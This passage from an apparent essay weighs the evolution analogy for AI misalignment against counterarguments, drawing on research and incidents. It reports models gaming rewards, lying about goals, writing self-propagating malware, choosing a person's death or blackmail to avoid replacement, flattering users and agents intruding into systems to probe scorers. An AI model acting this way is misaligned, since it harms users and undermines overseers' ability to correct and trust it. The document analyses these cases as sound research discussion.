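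If the explanation is right, different fine-tuned models should have changed in similar places. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides some support. It ranks each fine-tuned model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, by their connection to misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every model.

All three views can explain this result after the fact. The evolution argument predicts that training will have unintended effects, but human history offers no close parallel for this one. Muir's hens are a closer parallel, because selecting individual hens for eggs could also favour bullying. Pope and Barnett would probably point to the human text that the models learned from, in which people who secretly sabotage their users' programs tend to be dishonest about other things. But the result is hard to reconcile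 with a literal reading of "you do get what you train for", since the training examples contained only code.

A more useful test is whether researchers can predict the effect beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on a set of test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broader damage, but found no strong example. Both findings suggest that the data and the original model constrain the result quite tightly. This favours Pope's view over the claim that an AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict", though the findings concern faults that researchers already knew to look for.

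### When cheating earns a reward

Models can also discover bad behaviour that earns a reward, rather than learning it from chosen examples such as the insecure code. MacDiarmid and co-authors reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit flawed rewards went on to misbehave in other ways. When the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, although the models kept exploiting the rewards. The effect may depend on the model, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites other work in which two smaller Qwen models showed little or no wider misbehaviour after similar training.

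This result separates the views better than CoinRun does. The models earned their rewards by cheating in both cases, but describing the cheating differently changed what else they learned. Natural selection has no equivalent, because a gene spreads or dies out however anyone describes its effects. Human upbringing has one, since a child who learns to bluff in a card game, where bluffing is allowed, need not become a liar, but a child who gets away with lying to a teacher might. Someone reasoning from evolution alone would have had little reason to try changing the description.

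Researchers call this technique inoculation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* collects results on several remedies and reports that people can still get inoculated models to produce the unwanted behaviour. In one set of experiments on other kinds of behaviour, inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when someone explicitly asked them to. In another study, three remedies that developers use in commercial models reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it still appeared in response to particular triggers, including harmless prompts. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this pattern, in which a fix works where developers test it and the fault survives elsewhere.

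Agents can also try to find out how they are scored. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It judged in August that they had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent might do this because its goal is a high score for its own sake, or because its goal is to do the task properly and it is unsure what counts. Neither motive has a parallel among our ancestors or Belyaev's foxes, because they did not know what they were being selected for. The incident shows that agents may take unauthorised actions to learn about a test, but the reported motive is consistent with several different goals.

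### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence mainly from commercial language models. The edge cases they find worrying include Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They also cite xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and a fictional scenario in which nine out of ten models chose to let a person die, or at least acted this out, to avoid being replaced or altered. They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

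Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that these behaviours are rare. S.K. objects that Grok seems to have been responding to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could support, and that almost no person would react to that instruction by playing Hitler.

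This dispute is hard to resolve because it is easy to call any unintended behaviour alien, and also easy to call it human, since a model that learned from human writing will rarely do anything that nobody has written about. Yudkowsky and Soares have stranger examples that fit the label "alien" better. In Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them from threats. But the evolution argument doesn't depend on alien drives, because a model that wanted approval in a perfectly human way would still want something other than what its developers intended.

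The cases of delusion are more informative, because models answer, when asked, that encouraging a delusion is harmful. Evidently, a model can have knowledge of what people consider good and still not act on it. This counts against Pope's prediction that networks will easily connect human values to their decisions, but perhaps only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a model several hours into a conversation may have trouble using its knowledge, which would be a failure of competence rather than a sign of a different goal.

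How developers respond to such cases also matters. Outside testers found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-propagating malware when the testers' instructions invited that kind of reasoning. Anthropic kept working on the model and later said that the final version behaved roughly like other released models. It based this on similar scenarios, because it had no results for the final version on the same tests. Kraus notes that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try clever test cases and make changes. Here the developers did all three, as the breeding comparison would suggest.

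### Does the gap widen with ability?

Human desires diverged most visibly from genetic fitness after human abilities had grown. The evolution argument's most distinctive prediction is therefore that more capable models will depart further from what their developers intended.

Some evidence suggests that they have. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the openly available models that were consistently damaged by fine-tuning on insecure code were among the largest. Models that started out better aligned also tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), though they may have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Anthropic found that extreme actions, such as blackmail, were rare and difficult to elicit in the final Claude Opus 4 but still more common than in earlier models.

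Barnett and colleagues see the opposite trend. They say OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing problems. Newer models do follow instructions much better, but following instructions takes ability as well as the right motives, and GPT-1 could hardly follow instructions at all. Developers also put far more effort into the behaviour of later models. A cleaner test would be to train models of different sizes in the same way, check that each is able to do what the developers intended, and then give them all the same unfamiliar situations.

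Even a clear trend might not continue. Soares compares our first theories of AI to Newton's mechanics, which fitted many observations but failed at high energies. He also imagines training an AI to think as the mathematician John von Neumann would in many situations. The AI might apply those habits of thought to its own situation, realise that it wasn't human, and start asking what it really wanted. We couldn't learn from a record of a human's thoughts how a different kind of mind would answer that question.

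Whether anyone could see such a change coming depends partly on how suddenly abilities grow. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between AIs too weak to defeat humanity and AIs that could, and argue that a method has to work on the second kind at the first attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which can't take over the world but which nobody can simply switch off. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a sharp division.

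In Soares's example, a gradual increase in intelligence would give researchers slightly cleverer squirrels every year, and they could look for early, clumsy attempts at birth control. With a sudden jump, they would have only ordinary squirrels to study until it was too late. Clever AIs might also hide their early attempts, which squirrels would have no reason to do. A gradual increase would give developers more chances to test the argument, but only if tests of the AIs still gave informative results.
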